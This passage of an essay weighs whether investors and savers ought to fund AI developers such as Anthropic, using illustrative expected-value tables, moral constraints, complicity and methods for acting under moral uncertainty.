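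Carlsmith's closest link to funding is his pay. A commenter asked why he would accept Anthropic shares, since someone who judges whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially if Anthropic ever had to consider dropping out of the AI race. He decided to accept the shares for now, both for what he could donate and for his own freedom and family, but said he might give them up later. He already held listed stocks tied to AI, and he thinks the conflict is less direct there because an outsider has less influence over a company's decisions. By that reasoning, the bias of savers in index funds can't do much damage. But an employee who takes shares in place of salary also helps fund the company, which keeps the cash.

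### A 25% chance of a terrible mistake

Another Anthropic employee, who works on making its models more capable, wrote in an online discussion that this work lowered existential risk on balance but had about a 25% chance of being a horrible mistake and immensely harmful.

This 25% is the employee's credence that her work makes a catastrophe more likely, which is different from her credence in catastrophe itself. She could hold it even if she thought a catastrophe only 2% likely. Even if she is 75% confident that her work lowers the risk, it does harm in expectation if the harm of being wrong is more than three times the benefit of being right. Suppose the work lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points if she is right and raises it by 0.4 if she is wrong. On average, it then raises the risk by 0.025 points, or 2 million expected deaths.

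An investor with the same doubts has to pass the same test, and the phrase "immensely harmful" suggests she could fail it. She should therefore estimate both how likely she is to be wrong and how much harm her money would do if she were.

### Verdicts at four probabilities

The table compares two funders. The early investor puts $10 million into a new developer that is short of money, and joins its board. Others would have supplied a fifth of that money if she hadn't invested, so she adds $8 million to the developer's funding. The saver has $100,000 in an index fund, and her indirect stake in Anthropic adds $1.50 to its funding. The percentages are each funder's credence that superintelligence would kill everyone, whichever company builds it.

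All the figures here are illustrative. The expected-value calculation assumes that an extra $10 billion for a new developer brings superintelligence one month closer and raises the risk by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%. For a large company with plenty of cash, both effects are a tenth as big. The fixed limit is 2% for the whole industry. The constraint forbids imposing a risk of death above 0.5%, and the complicity rows use the same threshold for when a developer acts wrongly.

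| View | Funder | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Early investor | Invest | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Expected value | Saver | Stay | Stay | Leave | Leave |
| Fixed limit | Early investor | May invest | May invest | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fixed limit | Saver | May stay | May stay | Leave, if the limit covers existing shares | The same |
| Constraint | Early investor | May invest | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
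| Constraint | Saver | May stay | May stay | May stay | May stay |
| Complicity | Early investor | May invest | Refuse, unless her money makes people safer | The same | The same |
| Complicity | Saver | May stay | Leave if it is cheap | The same | The same |

Expected value favors the early investment only if the investor's credence in catastrophe is below about 0.6%. At 0.1%, her investment saves a net 3,500 or so lives in expectation, because the faster arrival of new medicine saves more lives than the added risk takes. At 1%, the investment leads to an expected net loss of about 2,300 lives, and at 10%, about 60,000.

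The saver's answer changes from staying to leaving at a credence of about 5%, because she also has to consider the cost of leaving. A fund without AI developers might charge her another $26 a year, or $520 over 20 years. If each life is valued at $1 million, staying does about $43 of harm at a credence of 1% and $1,130 at 10%. The change in her answer is the least certain one in the table. If her money had a tenth of the assumed effect, she could stay at 10% as well.

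Under the fixed limit, the answer changes for both funders once their credence passes 2%. The limit gives the saver a reason to leave only if she applies it to what she owns as well as what she funds.

Under the constraint, the early investor must refuse to fund the developer if her credence in catastrophe is above 0.5%, because a board member who helps plan the developer's work shares responsibility for the risk it imposes. The saver always stays far below the cut-off, since even at a credence of 50% she adds less than one in a trillion to anyone's risk of death.

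The complicity rows change at the same point, because nobody can be complicit unless the developer does wrong. The early investor can still defend herself by showing that her money makes people safer. The saver contributes so little that she has to leave only if doing so costs her almost nothing.

Nothing in the table changes between 10% and 50%, so two investors who disagree about which figure is right don't need to settle that to decide about funding. Whether the money raises or lowers the risk matters more. If the early investor's money lowered the risk by a tenth instead of raising it, she would save about 4,800 expected lives at a credence of 0.1% and more than 300,000 at 50%. On expected value, a funder who is sure that her money lowers the risk has more reason to invest the more dangerous she thinks superintelligence is. The constraint would still forbid her to invest at any credence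 above 0.5%.

### Choosing without knowing which moral view is right

An investor in that position may not know whether the constraint is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think her moral doubts don't affect what she ought to do, because that depends on the true moral principles and not on her beliefs about them. But she can't follow a principle she hasn't identified, and she still has to decide whether to invest.

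Suppose an investor gives 70% credence to the view that only expected results matter, and 30% to a constraint against helping to impose a serious risk on people without their consent. She believes that investing $10 million would save 1,000 lives in expectation.

She could act on the more likely view and invest. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show why this is a poor method. Her 70% credence in the results view might be split 25%, 25% and 20% among three versions that differ over how much future people count. All three favor investing, but the constraint is now the most likely single view, so she would have to refuse even though she has only divided up her beliefs differently.

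Asking which option is most likely to be right avoids this problem, since she is 70% confident that investing is right however she divides her views. But this method leaves out how much is at stake. Most people would refrain from an act that was 51% likely to be right and 49% likely to be a grave wrong if refraining would be at worst slightly wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, a person should take the strength of the reasons for it on each moral view, multiply by her credence in that view, and add up the results. They point out that people sometimes can't tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone who wonders whether chickens are persons may be unsure what chickens can experience or unsure what makes something a person, and it would be odd if whether she should eat chicken depended on which.

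To apply this method, the investor needs a common unit. Suppose that saving a life is worth the same on both views, and that someone certain of the constraint would break it only to save at least 5,000 lives. On the results view, investing is then worth 1,000 lives. On the constraint view it is worth 1,000 − 5,000, or −4,000. The weighted total is 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 4,000 = −500, so she should refuse. In general, she should invest only if

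lives saved > credence in the constraint × lives needed to override it

Here the right-hand side is 1,500. It would be 600 if 2,000 lives were enough to override the constraint, or 50 if she had only 1% credence in the stricter constraint. In either case, she should invest. A small credence in a constraint therefore doesn't automatically forbid funding. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about the duty to give to the poor. They think a 10% credence in a very demanding duty may be enough to require giving, but a credence below 1% may not be.

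The weak point is the common unit used to compare the two views. Suppose she multiplies every value on the constraint view by one-fifth. Anyone certain of that view should still act the same way, since breaking the constraint is still as bad as 5,000 deaths. But investing is now worth −800 on that view instead of −4,000, so the weighted total becomes 700 − 240 = 460, and she should invest. The choice of scale depends on whether believers in the constraint care more than others do about not endangering people, or care less about saving them, and we can't tell which from the constraint itself.

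If there is no fact about how two views compare, she can still give them an equal say. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every view. When there are only two options, the view with more credence then always determines the choice. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, which measures how widely the values a view assigns to options are spread around their average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that measuring variance over all possible options requires weighting infinitely many of them, and there is no obvious non-arbitrary way to do so.

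If a constraint is absolute, so that no number of lives could override it, breaking it seems infinitely bad, and even a 0.001% credence in it would be enough to forbid the investment. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a man who can save ten lives by lying and has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lies. If saving a life has the same value on the absolutist and non-absolutist views, he should not lie. But a lie might instead be equally bad on both views, in which case saving lives has almost no value on the absolutist view. In their example, about 0.01% credence in this second comparison is enough to favor lying.

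Suppose the investor could also give the $10 million to independent safety researchers, which would save an expected 900 lives without breaking the constraint. The table shows the best choice with and without this third option.

| How she compares the views | Invest or refuse | Invest, refuse or give |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the likelier view, counting the results view as one | Invest | Invest |
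| A life counts the same, and 2,000 lives override the constraint | Invest | Give |
| A life counts the same, and 5,000 lives override it | Refuse | Give |
| The same, with the constraint view's values divided by five | Invest | Give |
| Best and worst options equally far apart on both views, and 5,000 lives override the constraint | Invest | Give |
| A life counts the same, and nothing overrides the constraint | Refuse | Give |

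Giving is the better choice in every row except the first because it is nearly as good as investing on one view and much better on the other. If she has an alternative like this, she doesn't have to work out how to compare moral views. But this depends on safety researchers being able to use the money well. If her gift would save only 300 lives, investing would again be the better choice in the second, fourth and fifth rows, and her decision would again depend on how she compares the two views.
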